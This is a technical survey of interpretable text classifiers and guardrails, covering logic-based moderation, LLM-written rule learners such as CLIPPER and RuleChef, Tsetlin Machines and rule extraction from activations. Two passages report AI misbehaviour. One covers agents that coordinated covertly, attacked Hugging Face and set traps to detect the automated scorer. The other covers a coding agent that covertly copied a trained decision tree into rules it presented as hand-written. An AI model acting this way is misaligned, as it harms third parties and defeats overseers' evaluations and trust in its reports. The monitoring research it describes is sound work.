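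A direct rule can raise the probability of "unsafe" but never lower it. The system will still flag a message that scores 0.9 for "unsafe" and near zero in every category, and none of the rules will explain why. The neural models' overall score can thus bypass the rules, much like the extra text features in CLMN.

Kang and Li can set the weights without real messages. They draw random category scores, discard combinations that clearly contradict an indirect rule, and label each remaining combination unsafe if any score exceeds 0.5. They then choose the weights that best reproduce these labels. On the two datasets that had training messages, learning the weights from those messages gave similar results.

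Across six datasets, R²-Guard's area under the precision-recall curve averaged 0.869, compared with 0.776 for the best single moderation model. An ensemble that takes the highest score from the same scoring models R²-Guard uses reached 0.816. This comparison is the most informative because the two systems differ only in how they combine the scores, so the gain of 0.053 must come from that difference. It doesn't prove that the logic is responsible, because a logistic regression on the same scores would also let several moderately high scores add up, and Kang and Li didn't try one.

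R²-Guard caught more of the messages that attackers had altered to avoid detection than the other systems did, but it missed many that the attackers had substantially reworded.

Each added category doubles the amount of calculation. Twenty categories and the overall verdict give about 2.1 million possible worlds. Kang and Li therefore group related categories and apply the rules to one group at a time. Four groups of five would need only 256 worlds, but this ignores links between groups. In their tests, grouping cut the time for this step from 0.112 to 0.006 seconds per message without lowering the average result. The scoring models take much longer, about 1.3 seconds.

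Kang and Li write in the abstract that R²-Guard can adapt to new categories "by simply editing the reasoning graph", but in their experiment they added a scoring model for each new category as well as the rules. A company that wanted to ban gambling tips would need a model that recognises them before it could use a rule about them. The company could change a weight or add a rule about existing categories without a new model.

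A moderator can cite the category scores and the rules that link them to the verdict. The moderator can also measure how much one rule mattered by removing it and recalculating the probability, which returns to 0.30 in the example. The self-harm score of 0.8 is still as opaque as a concept score.

### Splitting a policy into clauses

A category such as "self-harm" may leave out most of what a policy says on the subject. *Neurosymbolic Language Reasoning as Satisfiability Modulo Theory* (Oh, Stern and colleagues, 2026) describes Logitext, a system that stays closer to the policy's text. A person marks the clauses in a policy and writes a formula that connects them. A language model judges whether each clause is true of a message, and a logic solver combines the answers. A solver is a program that looks for values that make a set of formulas true, or establishes that there are none.

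One policy in the paper defines disruptive behaviour through five clauses:

- **C1:** the message addresses a group, not just an individual.
- **C2:** ethnicity, gender, nationality or a similar trait defines the group.
- **C3:** the message shows bias, for example by stereotyping.
- **C4:** the message relates to violence.
- **C5:** the message relates to genocide.

The formula is

> disruptive = C1 AND C2 AND (C3 OR C4 OR C5)

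For "Americans love ice cream", Oh and colleagues count C1 and C2 as true. C4 and C5 are clearly false, so the result depends on whether the language model classifies the sentence as a stereotype. If it does, the policy forbids the message. The formula can't determine whether the sentence is a stereotype, but it shows the moderator which judgment decided the case.

Classifying a message barely needs a solver, since one line of ordinary code could evaluate this formula. The solver is more useful for finding which combinations of clauses lead to a given verdict. Seven combinations of the five clauses make a message disruptive, and only one of them involves neither violence nor genocide. Logitext can list such combinations and ask the language model to write a message for each. It then checks each message against every clause and has the model revise it if necessary. A moderator could use the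 results to see what a policy forbids before applying it to anyone. GPT-5 missed over 99% of the valid combinations when it had to find them without a solver.

A formula can also reveal loopholes. The fraud policy in the paper covers hacking, cheating and online fraud, but it exempts messages about legitimate promotional codes:

> fraud = (hacking or cheating OR online fraud) AND NOT legitimate code

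Read literally, this rule exempts a message that offers a real promotional code and also asks for the reader's password. The prose policy has the same gap, where it is easier to overlook. A moderator could close the gap by applying the exemption only to the part about cheating.

Oh and colleagues tested moderation with five policies of 6 to 22 clauses each. Logitext, with GPT-4o judging the clauses, classified messages more accurately than GPT-4o given an ordinary prompt with a few solved examples. This is weak evidence, because each policy had only 12 messages. Oh and colleagues also found that stronger models lose less accuracy when they handle the logic themselves, so current models may gain less from a formula than GPT-4o did.

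On LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks, Logitext did worse than the ordinary prompt in the first tests, which again used 12 examples per task. Oh and colleagues then repeated the LegalBench tests with 100 examples per task and some general language tasks with 50 each, but they did not repeat the moderation tests. The table shows the share of correct answers on the LegalBench tasks and on the two general tasks closest to moderation.

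| Task | Ordinary prompt | Logitext |
|---|---|---|
| **LegalBench** | | |
| Length of a warranty | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Diversity jurisdiction | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Housing law | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Supply chains: verification | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Supply chains: certification | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| **Close to moderation** | | |
| Inappropriate passages | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Abusive messages | 0.75 | 0.63 |

Logitext does better on four of the five legal tasks, but its average is slightly lower (0.59 compared with 0.61) because it does so badly on the fifth. It also does clearly worse on abusive messages, the task most like moderation.

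Oh and colleagues found two main causes of error in their first LegalBench tests. Sometimes the language model misjudged a clause, although it answered correctly when given the whole question at once. In other cases, the formula was wrong because the person marking the clauses had treated a list of examples in the legal text, such as "x, y and z", as conditions that must all hold. The solver followed the formula as written and so applied the wrong rule.

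### Guardrails that read the policy as prose

Writing a formula takes effort. Several recent guardrails instead receive the policy as a list of ordinary sentences along with the message, so a moderator can change the policy by rewriting a sentence. This makes the policy easier to edit than with the other methods, but it is harder to be sure that an edit will have the intended effect.

Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, test whether the verdicts of such guardrails depend on the policy. For each message that violated a policy, they deleted only the violated clauses, so that the correct verdict became "safe". DynaGuard-8B, an earlier guardrail of this kind, changed its verdict in only 36% of cases. Qwen3-4B, a general language model with half as many parameters, changed its verdict in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it first reasoned in writing. Reordering the clauses also lowered DynaGuard-8B's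 accuracy on one dataset from 81.7% to about 74.2%.

Li and colleagues designed LPG (Latent Policy Guardrail) to depend more closely on the clauses. They trained it on about 40,000 messages, varying the policy list and its order so that it couldn't rely on a clause's position. LPG answers "safe" or, for example, "unsafe, policy 4". Before answering, it goes through ten reasoning steps, which consist of lists of numbers inside the network instead of words. This makes it about 11 times as fast as Qwen3-4B with written reasoning, taking 0.75 seconds per message instead of 8.4. During training, another component learned to turn the numbers into a written summary, but LPG doesn't use it afterwards.

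On GuardSet-X, LPG was 96.9% accurate and DynaGuard-8B 81.7%, though LPG had trained on other examples from the same dataset. The more relevant test reordered many of the policy lists and deleted the violated clauses from some of them. On that test, LPG scored 72.2% and DynaGuard-8B 71.8%, so LPG's special training gave it almost no advantage over the larger model.

A moderator can cite the policy number that LPG gives, but LPG outputs the word "unsafe" before the number, so it may select a policy to fit a verdict it has already produced. Li and colleagues also measure only whether the verdict is right and don't report how often LPG names the right policy.

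AdaGuard (Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues, October 2026) gives a separate verdict for each policy. A message counts as a violation if it violates at least one policy. This rule is a logical OR, so part of the decision is formal. AdaGuard can also write an explanation before each verdict, and it learned to do so mainly for policies it predicts will be difficult.

With this selective reasoning, AdaGuard's F1 on policies not seen in training was 88.2% for whether a message violated any policy and about 80% for the separate verdicts on each policy. AdaGuard is therefore better at detecting a violation than at identifying which policy was violated, and the person who wrote the message may care most about which policy it was.

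Unlike LPG, AdaGuard writes out reasoning that a moderator can read, but this reasoning can also mislead. Kazemi Rad and colleagues compared verdicts with and without reasoning during training. Near the end of training, in the cases where AdaGuard used reasoning, about 23% of verdicts were wrong without it and correct with it, while about 17% were correct without it and wrong with it. Some of these differences may be random, because the two verdicts came from separate runs. Across all the safety tests, selective reasoning raised average F1 only from 89.3% to 90.3%, while the average time per message rose from 2.6 to 7.5 seconds.

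Kazemi Rad and colleagues acknowledge that they have not fully tested how AdaGuard handles badly written policies. They generated their test policies the same way as the training policies, so AdaGuard could do worse on a real company's rules.

### What formal combination guarantees

In Logitext, once the language model has judged the clauses, the solver always applies the formula in the same way, so two messages with the same clause judgments get the same label. A moderator can also check the calculation by hand. If C4 is the only reason a message counts as disruptive, deleting C4 from the formula will change the verdict, as long as the other judgments stay the same. When DynaGuard-8B was tested this way, its verdict did not change in nearly two thirds of cases.

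But the guarantee doesn't cover the judgments themselves. Sadowski and Chudziak (2025) state this limit in *Explainable Rule Application via Structured Prompting* and illustrate it with the LegalBench task on hearsay, which US courts define as an out-of-court statement introduced to prove that what it asserts is true. In one example, a police officer at the scene asks Martin whether he punched James, and Martin smiles and nods. A language model has to decide whether the nod is a statement, whether it happened out of court and what it is supposed to prove. A solver then applies the legal definition.

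With OpenAI's o1 making these judgments, F1 was 0.784, compared with 0.714 for an ordinary prompt with examples. F1 rose to 0.929 when Sadowski and Chudziak also asked about opposites, for example both whether the statement was made out of court and whether it was made in court. The definition of hearsay stayed the same, so the improvement came from better judgments about the facts.

The same method with the same definition did worse than an ordinary prompt for four of the six models tested. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, scored 0.782 with the ordinary prompt but 0.701 with the method, because it classified about 80% of the examples as hearsay when fewer than half were. All six models are old, and newer ones would probably judge the facts better.

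Sadowski and Chudziak also gave o1 the same definitions but let it do everything in one step, without a solver. F1 was 0.835, compared with 0.929 for the version with separate steps and a solver. They attribute the difference to both the steps and the solver. The experiment doesn't show how much the solver contributed by itself, and since the definition is short, it may not have been much.

A formula that combines clauses also combines the language model's errors on them, and a solver does not reduce those errors. Suppose a policy forbids ten things, and the model wrongly detects each one in 3% of harmless messages. If these errors are independent, an OR over the ten clauses flags 26% of all harmless messages. An AND instead misses messages it should catch. If the model recognises each of three required conditions 90% of the time, again independently, the formula catches only 73% of the messages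 that meet all three.

Some clause errors don't change the final label. Oh and colleagues ran messages through a longer version of the disruptive behaviour policy 100 times each, with a small language model judging the clauses. For most messages, the model got at least one clause wrong, but the final label could still be right. If a message attacks a group for its nationality and the model wrongly adds gender, the OR over the traits is true either way. The moderator might give the right verdict with a wrong reason. If no other trait applies, the same mistake can change the verdict.

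The errors were also fairly consistent. For a given message and clause, the model was usually either right in nearly every run or wrong in nearly every run, and it misread a few clauses, including the one on gender, across many messages. Such errors are easier to find and fix than random ones. A moderator who has a set of messages with correct answers for each clause can see which clauses the model misjudges, reword them and test them again. However, a policy with 21 clauses needs 21 human judgments per message, while an ordinary classifier needs one.

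## Rules written by language models

In Logitext and in guardrails whose policy is written in prose, a language model reads every message. A language model can also write rules in advance and not be used to classify texts afterwards. How much a reader can check then depends on how the system uses the rules. Some systems use them to label training texts for a neural network, which then makes the decisions. Others use the rules themselves as the classifier.

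### Rules that label training texts

Weak supervision trains a classifier on labels that come from rough rules or similar sources instead of from people. The rule "if a message contains *refund*, it is a complaint" can label a million messages in seconds. Some of the labels will be wrong, but a network trained on them may do better than the rule, because it also learns from other words in those messages, such as "money back". The trained network works without the rule, as a distilled student does.

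Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *RulePrompt*, use a language model to find such rules. Their method needs only the category names and a collection of unlabelled texts. It gives the model each text followed by an unfinished sentence, "It is about ___ news", and records the words that the model considers most likely in the gap. These predictions also provide a first guess at each text's category. For each category, the method then looks for single words that come up often in the texts with the most certain labels, and for pairs of words that come up often in somewhat less certain ones. It joins them into a rule in DNF. Li and colleagues point out that "penalty" alone does not indicate sports news, but that "penalty" with "goal" probably does, while "penalty" with "company" suggests business. A rule for sports might therefore be:

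> IF "sports" OR ("penalty" AND "goal"), THEN sports.

The rules help the model relabel the texts. The model then trains further on the new labels, which also lead to new rules, and the cycle repeats. Li and colleagues report that this method was markedly more accurate than earlier weakly supervised methods.

The rule doesn't work as a classifier, although it looks like one. The atom "penalty" means that the model would put this word in the gap, whether or not the article contains it. To classify an article, the method turns the rule into a piece of text, measures the article's similarity to that text in two ways, adds a third score based on the individual words, and averages the results. It never checks whether the rule is true of the article, so an article can be classified as sports without satisfying the rule for sports.

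The main alternative to weak supervision is to label texts by hand, and a small number may be enough. In the FA-RNN experiments on general questions, hand-written patterns lost their advantage over an ordinary network once it had about 500 labelled examples. Labels from rough rules could lose their advantage in the same way.

### Rules as the classifier

In *RuleChef*, Kovács, Verdha and Recski (2026) use a language model to write rules. Two of them had worked on POTATO, which relies on people to accept or edit its rules, and RuleChef gives most of that work to the language model. The model writes regular expressions from labelled examples. A program tests them on held-out examples, shows the model a sample of the mistakes, and prompts it for corrections. The program keeps a correction only if precision on the held-out examples rises or F1 does not fall. The finished system runs only the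 regular expressions, which took 0.6 milliseconds per excerpt on court decisions, compared with about 1.5 seconds for a prompted language model.

*Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data* (Kumar, Cohen and Cohen, 2026) presents CLIPPER, a method in which a language model that can write code writes one rule at a time. CLIPPER adapts SLIPPER, a rule learner that William Cohen and Yoram Singer published in 1999. Both use boosting, which builds an accurate classifier out of simple ones by concentrating each new one on the examples that the earlier ones got wrong. SLIPPER finds each rule by trying out conditions such as "the text contains *refund*" and combining the best of them, a search that CLIPPER replaces with a request to the language model.

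In a task with two classes, CLIPPER treats the rarer class as positive. It starts with a default rule that assigns every text to the other class, and it weights the training examples so that the two classes count about equally. Each round then goes as follows:

1. A program draws up to 100 training examples, with a higher chance for examples that have higher weights.
2. It shows them to the language model, with their labels and weights, and asks for one rule that picks out a cluster of positive examples. The model writes the rule as a short Python function.
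3. The program runs this function on all the training examples, including those the model has not seen. It adds up the weights of the positive examples that the rule covers (p) and of the negative ones (q). The weights of all the examples add up to 1.
4. The program keeps the rule if √p − √q is larger than it would be for a rule that covered everything. Otherwise it discards the rule and strengthens the default.
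5. If it keeps the rule, it lowers the weights of the positive examples that the rule covers and raises those of the negative ones, so that the next sample contains more of what the rules still get wrong.

A rule that the program keeps gets the weight

> α = ½ log((p + ε)/(q + ε))

where log is the natural logarithm and ε is 1/(2n) for n training examples. The ε keeps the weight finite when a rule covers no negative examples.

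Suppose there are 100 training messages, 50 of them complaints, each with a weight of 0.01. The model proposes "contains *refund* AND NOT contains *thanks*", which covers 20 complaints and 5 other messages. Then p is 0.20, q is 0.05 and ε is 0.005. The difference √0.20 − √0.05 is 0.22, which is higher than the 0 that a rule covering every message would get, so the program keeps the rule. The rule's weight is ½ log(0.205/0.055), or 0.66. The program multiplies the weight of each covered complaint by e^−0.66, which is 0.52, and the weight of each other covered message by e^0.66, which is 1.93. It then rescales all the message weights to add up to 1.

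| Messages | Number | Weight of each before | Weight of each after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints that the rule covers | 20 | 0.0100 | 0.0055 |
| Other messages that it covers | 5 | 0.0100 | 0.0203 |
| Messages that it does not cover | 75 | 0.0100 | 0.0105 |

The question "Where can I read your refund policy?" now has almost four times the weight of a complaint that the rule identified correctly. It is therefore more likely to be in the next sample, which would give the model an example of "refund" in a harmless question.

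To classify a new text, CLIPPER adds the weights of all the rules that cover it to the default's negative weight, and predicts the positive class if the total is above zero. No language model runs at this stage. A person can justify a label by listing the rules that cover the text and checking the sum.

The weighted vote over any set of CLIPPER rules can also be written using AND and OR. CLIPPER keeps only rules for which p exceeds q, so every rule adds to the total and only the default subtracts from it. Suppose the default is −0.50 and three rules have weights of 0.66, 0.30 and 0.25. The first rule alone is enough for a positive label, while the other two are enough only together, so the classifier is equivalent to "rule 1 OR (rule 2 AND rule 3)". With a dozen rules, however, the list of combinations may be much longer than the list of weights.

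### Tests on spam and reviews

Kumar and colleagues tested CLIPPER with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a cheap language model from Google. The table shows the percentage of errors in detecting spam among text messages and YouTube comments, and in classifying single sentences from Amazon, IMDb and Yelp reviews. HS-Tree learns decision trees from TF-IDF scores, which are high for words that are frequent in one text and rare in others. With 200 or more training examples, it did best among the older readable methods. All figures are averages over ten random training sets.

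| Dataset | CLIPPER, 50 examples | CLIPPER, 750 | SLIPPER, 750 | HS-Tree, 750 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMS spam | 8.4 | 2.0 | 3.7 | 6.1 |
| YouTube spam | 18.1 | 8.3 | 34.0 | 6.6 |
| Amazon | 36.7 | 19.2 | 29.0 | 29.1 |
| IMDb | 40.7 | 24.8 | 34.7 | 37.2 |
| Yelp | 37.3 | 19.6 | 28.8 | 27.4 |
| Average | 28.2 | 14.8 | 26.0 | 21.3 |

CLIPPER is clearly better than SLIPPER and HS-Tree on reviews, but HS-Tree beats it on YouTube comments. SLIPPER's result on YouTube is strange, because its error rose from 22.5% with 200 training comments to 34.0% with 750. Without the YouTube dataset, CLIPPER's average lead over SLIPPER would still be almost eight points.

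CLIPPER can use regular expressions, while SLIPPER can test only whether a word is present, but this explains little of the difference in their error. When Kumar and colleagues restricted CLIPPER to the same word tests, its average error with 750 examples was 16.4%, still 9.6 percentage points below SLIPPER's. The language model must therefore supply better words. It probably associates "dreadful" with unfavourable text even if the word never occurs in the sample, whereas SLIPPER can use only words that occur in the training data.

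Kumar and colleagues also attribute CLIPPER's lead to background knowledge, and they tested this on tables of attributes, such as people's age and education. When they replaced the names of the attributes, values and classes with meaningless codes, CLIPPER's average error over eight datasets rose from 22.7% to 23.8%. This erased its small lead over SLIPPER, which does not use the meaning of names and had an error of 23.1% with the same amount of training data. The researchers did not run a similar test on text, where background knowledge probably matters more.

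Some of that knowledge could come from the test datasets, which have been public for years. To check this, Kumar and colleagues tested the methods on finding papers that use machine learning, using abstracts of economics papers with labels published after Flash-Lite's training had ended. With 750 training abstracts, CLIPPER's error was 6.9% and SLIPPER's was 8.4%. When CLIPPER was restricted to word tests, its error was 9.0%, slightly worse than SLIPPER's. CLIPPER's lead is much smaller than on the older datasets, which may mean that the model had seen those before. The difference may also arise because papers on machine learning tend to use a few telltale terms that SLIPPER can find without help, while reviewers can praise a meal in many different ways.

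Rules did badly on a task with many classes. The classifier had to pick which of 55 medical calculators a doctor would need, given a patient's notes. With 3,302 training notes, CLIPPER was right 28.5% of the time and SLIPPER 30.9%. With only 220 training notes, CLIPPER did better than SLIPPER, at 23.9% compared with 18.6%.

### Bank queries and the price of readable rules

The most direct comparison with RuleChef uses BANKING77, a set of questions from bank customers. Kumar and colleagues used five of its 77 intents, such as asking about exchange rates or about a card that has not arrived, with 40 test questions each. CLIPPER learned up to six rules for each intent, at most 30 in all, and chose the intent whose matching rules had the highest total weight. In its best version, the language model could also test a draft condition up to six times per rule and see p and q for the whole training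 set.

With 50 training questions, that version had an error rate of 14.6%, compared with 53.7% for RuleChef. The rates were 8.0% and 39.7% with 200 questions, and 8.4% and 34.9% with 600. Both systems used Flash-Lite. RuleChef's error rate was high mainly because its rules matched only about half of the test questions, and the rest were assigned to the most common intent. However, RuleChef is designed to favour precision over recall. In Kovács and colleagues' own test, which used the language model Kimi K2, its 126 rules labelled 62.5% of the questions, and 97.6% of those labels were correct.

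Kumar and colleagues compared CLIPPER only with other methods that produce readable classifiers. They did not train a network such as BERT on the same examples or use Flash-Lite to classify the texts directly, so their results do not show how much accuracy is lost by using rules. Kovács and colleagues tested opaque classifiers on BANKING77, which allows a rough estimate of this loss.

| Classifier | Correct labels, of all questions |
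|---|---|
| Kimi K2, prompted | 98.0% |
| DeBERTa, without training on the task | 96.5% |
| Logistic regression on sentence embeddings | 95.0% |
| CLIPPER, 200 training questions | 92.0% |
| RuleChef | 61.0% |

The CLIPPER figure comes from a different paper, and the test sets may not be identical. Kovács and colleagues mention 25 intents in one place and five in another, but Kumar and colleagues ran their script and found five. If the sets match, CLIPPER's rules score three points lower than logistic regression on embeddings and six points lower than a prompted language model. Five well-separated intents are an easy case, and the gap is probably larger on review sentences, where CLIPPER misclassified about a fifth to a quarter.

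An operator could also use rules for the questions they match and send the rest to a language model. Based on RuleChef's published figures, about 97.8% of all labels would be correct if Kimi K2 were 98% accurate on the remaining questions too. The true figure might be a little lower, because the remaining questions are likely to be harder than average. In return, a readable rule would decide five out of eight questions at almost no cost. RuleChef can also learn from a language model's answers instead of human labels, in which case the rules imitate the model.

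### A Tsetlin Machine with borrowed words

A Tsetlin Machine learns rules without gradients or a language model. Each rule, called a clause, is an AND of atoms such as "contains *rain*" or "NOT contains *rain*". The machine keeps a counter for every atom in every clause, and the clause includes the atom when the counter is in the upper half of its range. When a clause for sports holds for a text about sports, training tends to raise the counters of atoms that are true of the text and lower the others. When the clause holds for a text about politics, training raises the counters of excluded atoms that are false for that text. Once the clause includes one of these atoms, it no longer holds for the text. Half the clauses for each class vote for it and half vote against it, and the machine chooses the class with the largest difference between votes for and votes against.

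Like SLIPPER, a Tsetlin Machine can learn only from words in its training data. *LLM-Guided Semantic Bootstrapping for Interpretable Text Classification with Tsetlin Machines* (Gao, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-4o to supply more words. GPT-4o splits each class into likely reasons, such as "positive because of the plot", and writes 200 short sample texts for each. A first Tsetlin Machine, which cannot use NOT, learns clauses from these texts. The words with the highest counters form a list for each reason, and the list for the plot example includes "story", "engaging" and "twist". When a real text activates clauses for a reason, the system adds that reason's words to the text. A second Tsetlin Machine learns to classify the enlarged texts.

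| Dataset | Tsetlin Machine | With GPT-4o's help | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (topics) | 88.3 | 93.1 | 94.8 |
| R8 (news topics, 8 classes) | 96.2 | 97.9 | 97.5 |
| R52 (news topics, 52 classes) | 84.6 | 94.5 | 94.3 |
| IMDb (film reviews) | 90.6 | 92.1 | 93.5 |
| SST2 (sentences from film reviews) | 75.6 | 85.2 | 94.0 |

On topic classification and long reviews, the helped machine matches or nearly matches BERT. On the short sentences of SST2, it scores almost ten points higher than the plain machine but still nine points lower than BERT. Gao and colleagues took the figures for BERT and the plain machine from earlier publications, so small differences in the table mean little.

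This system classifies texts without running a language model, and every clause is readable. But a clause can hold because of words that the text does not contain. In an example from Gao and colleagues, the system adds "plot", "twist" and several other words to the sentence "A crazy ride with a twisted ending", and the clause "plot AND twist AND ending" then labels it positive. A reader who sees this clause beside the original sentence will not find "plot" there.

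Another example from Gao and colleagues is "There was no evidence of immunosuppression", from a dataset of cancer research. The system adds "immune", "suppression" and "evasion". The clause "immune AND suppression" then holds, and the sentence gets a label for tumours that evade the immune system. Gao and colleagues count this as a success because it agrees with the dataset's label. But the clause ignores the word "no", so it would also hold for the opposite statement. They acknowledge that banning NOT from the first machine makes negation harder to capture. An interface could at least mark the added words and show which clause of the first machine added them.

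### Sorting over a million messages from AI agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks found a way to exchange messages through a shared software store. Hundreds of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated with help from a researcher at Redwood Research. The investigators sorted 1,200,597 entries from the agents' message board using regular expressions that they developed with AI agents (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

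The patterns mostly look at how an entry begins, because the agents had settled on conventions for this. For example, one pattern for coordination is

`^zzHOLD(?:_|[0-9]|$)`

One pattern matches any entry that starts with "zzHOLD" followed by an underscore, a digit or nothing. Others match questions by openings such as "zzASK". The patterns classified 1,048,169 entries as pieces of files, 37,597 as shared information or ideas, 19,327 as questions or requests, and 13,753 as results, coordination or automated logs. The remaining 81,751 matched no category. Most of these looked like further pieces of files, and METR left them unsorted rather than add patterns that might cause more false positives.

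Kumar and colleagues cite this work as a case for readable classifiers. They argue that having a language model sort the messages directly was undesirable, because the investigators had noticed that AI agents described other agents' deceptive behaviour too charitably. A pattern that checks for "zzHOLD" does not have this bias. METR used regular expressions for questions that could be answered from the form of a message, but it used language models where the meaning mattered. GPT-5.6 Sol searched the agents' transcripts for twelve kinds of behaviour, including attempts to deceive people, and GPT-5.6 Terra assigned messages to the projects they belonged to.

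AI agents wrote the details of most of the patterns, and METR is not fully confident that the patterns do what the investigators intended. The investigators did not have time to read every pattern closely, so they looked at samples of the entries that each category did and did not catch. They had a stronger test for files. They used deliberately broad patterns to find possible pieces, then tried to reassemble and decode them, which worked for 4,489 files. They had no such test for traps that agents set to detect when the automated scorer was running. The patterns for these traps found 351 entries, and METR expects most of them to be false positives.

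Because the patterns are published, outsiders can also see what each category covers. For instance, messages that begin with "zzTHANKS" or "zzSORRY" count as sharing information or ideas. Someone who wanted to know how many ideas the agents exchanged could remove those patterns and recount.

### Brittle, overfitted and overlong rules

One of CLIPPER's rules for medical notes records a patient's sex as female if the note contains "woman", "female" or "girl". The rule would also match a note about a man who fell ill after visiting "a woman with influenza". Other rules can outvote it, but only if the language model has written rules that cover such cases.

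RuleChef produced a similar error when Kovács and colleagues used it to find personal details in court decisions. A rule for quantities also matched case numbers such as 1432/03, and F1 for quantities was only 5.7%. After they told the language model in one sentence never to match such numbers, F1 rose to 35.6%. Comments on two other rules brought much smaller gains. F1 for details such as nationality and profession, which nobody had commented on, fell by 2.7 points. Results vary by about that much between runs, but the drop is a reason to retest the whole set of rules after each repair.

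The faulty rule had been right on both of the held-back examples it matched. RuleChef therefore ranks rules by a cautious estimate of their precision, the Wilson lower bound. At the usual 95% confidence level, this bound is 34% for a rule with two correct matches out of two and 89% for one with 95 out of 100. CLIPPER's formula is less cautious. Among 100 equally weighted examples, a rule that covers only two examples, both positive, gets a weight of 0.80, while the refund rule, with 20 correct matches, gets 0.66. CLIPPER also calculates these weights on the training examples, including those the model was given when it wrote the rule. It guards against overfitting mainly by limiting the number of rounds, and it sets that limit by cross-validating SLIPPER.

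Checking the rules on held-back examples helps. When Kovács and colleagues let the model correct its rules without this check, F1 for dates, numbers and codes fell from 74.2% to 63.2%, because the new rules fitted the mistakes the model had just been shown. With the check, F1 rose to 83.5%. The check also exposed rules that were little more than lists of names from the training texts. One that listed institutions such as "House of Lords" had a precision of 47%.

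Held-back examples from the same source as the training data share its quirks. The YouTube comments in the CLIPPER experiments come from only five videos, and the random split puts comments on the same video into both the training set and the test set. A rule that relied on something specific to one video could therefore do well in the test but fail on comments from other videos. A reader might notice such a rule if it is short enough to read, as Lee and colleagues noticed "vegas" in SELOR's rules.

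Nothing in these systems guarantees that the rules will be easy to understand. CLIPPER prompts the language model for a single AND of conditions but accepts any function that runs. For tables of attributes, Kumar and colleagues report an average of 9.6 rules when CLIPPER had 2,000 training examples and no extra help, and up to 74 in a version with more help. They give no counts for text classification. Rules for extracting one value from medical notes, such as a patient's weight, typically came to about 80 lines of code. One of METR's patterns for files lists 34 possible openings, including "BKNGH" and "D56FNEW". Only someone who knows the message board could judge whether "BKNGH" belongs on the list, although anyone can check whether a message starts with it.

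A readable rule also doesn't show how it was produced. For comparison with CLIPPER, Kumar and colleagues asked general coding agents to study tables of data and write if-then rules. In 10 of 24 runs, OpenAI's Sol installed standard machine-learning software instead. In one of these runs, it trained a decision tree and copied its branches into the requested format. The submitted rules looked like any others, and the researchers learned what Sol had done from the logs. When they explicitly forbade learning algorithms, Sol's average error on the seven main datasets rose from 20.7% to 22.9%.

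## Recovering rules from a trained language model

CLIPPER builds a new classifier out of rules. An organisation that already has an accurate neural classifier may prefer to keep it and fit rules to its decisions. This requires no retraining and leaves those decisions unchanged, and an auditor can use the rules to look for faults, such as a harmless word that the classifier treats as a sign of abuse. The rules are fitted to the classifier's outputs instead of the true labels because the aim is high fidelity, which means reproducing its mistakes as well as its correct decisions.

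Researchers have recovered rules from language models that judge whether a text is harmful. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies* (2025) presents GloVE, a method that summarises rules for individual verdicts into one overall policy. In *J-Miner*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) build rules from the classifier's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while classifying a text.

### Translating activations into words

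A language model represents each token, which is a word or part of a word, as a long list of numbers that every layer updates. After the last layer, the model multiplies this list by a fixed matrix W to score how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. A technique called the logit lens applies W to the list from a middle layer. But middle layers represent information differently from the last one, so the result is often unreadable.

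The Jacobian lens adds a translation step. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, start from the fact that a small change to the numbers in a middle layer also changes the numbers in the last layer, both for the same token and for later ones. A Jacobian matrix records the size of each of these effects. The effects differ from text to text, so the researchers average them over a thousand texts to get one matrix J for each layer. If h is the list of numbers for a token in that layer, the word scores are

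> W × norm(J × h)

where norm is the rescaling that the model always applies before W. The highest-scoring words are those that h would make the model more likely to produce, now or later, on average over many contexts. The logit lens is the special case in which J leaves h unchanged.

The lens can output only single tokens, so the concept "prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and some of its results make no sense to people. It is also an approximation, which *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) describes as an estimate of the outputs the model is heading towards, with errors where the network does not behave linearly.

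### From words to a scorecard

Gao and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, separately for each classification task and then froze it. J-Miner keeps the three highest-scoring words for every token of a text in each of the model's last ten layers. A word is active for the text if J-Miner keeps it at least once. J-Miner ignores label names and similar words, such as "positive", because they would reveal the answer.

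It then ranks the words by the difference in how often they are active in the two classes. Suppose "worse" is active in 60% of the texts that the classifier labels negative and in 10% of those it labels positive, a gap of 0.5. If both classes count equally, the best rule using only this word has a fidelity of ½ + ½ × 0.5, or 75%. The 16 words with the largest gaps become true-or-false variables.

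J-Miner fits two kinds of rule to these variables. One is a Boolean formula with at most five atoms. The other is a scorecard, a logistic regression that is fitted to the classifier's labels and predicts the positive class if the weighted sum is above zero.

In the sentiment test, the classifier labels a text containing "the 1st twilight is soooo bad" as negative. The lens finds "bad" and "worse", although "worse" is not in the text. It also finds "amazing" at the token "soooo", perhaps because people often stretch "so" before praise. On the scorecard, "amazing" counts towards a positive label, but "bad" and "worse" outweigh it and the total is −2.255. The Boolean formula also gives a negative label, because it allows a positive one only if "bad" and "worse" are both inactive.

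### Agreement on six tasks

The table shows the fidelity of the scorecards on texts not used to fit them. The literal-word rules come from the same procedure, but their variables are words that occur in the text. All figures are percentages.

| Task | Classifier's accuracy | Fidelity, 1 variable | Fidelity, 16 variables | Fidelity, 16 literal words | Accuracy, 16 variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
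| SMS spam | 98.0 | 95.0 | 98.3 | 92.3 | 98.3 |
| Sentiment | 90.5 | 69.8 | 84.3 | 62.3 | 80.8 |
| Formality | 94.8 | 83.3 | 95.3 | 78.7 | 92.5 |
| IMDb reviews | 94.5 | 76.0 | 89.5 | 69.8 | 88.0 |
| Toxicity | 85.5 | 77.8 | 90.5 | 61.0 | 84.3 |
| Sarcasm | 88.8 | 58.3 | 75.0 | 66.3 | 73.8 |
| Average | 92.0 | 76.7 | 88.8 | 71.7 | 86.3 |

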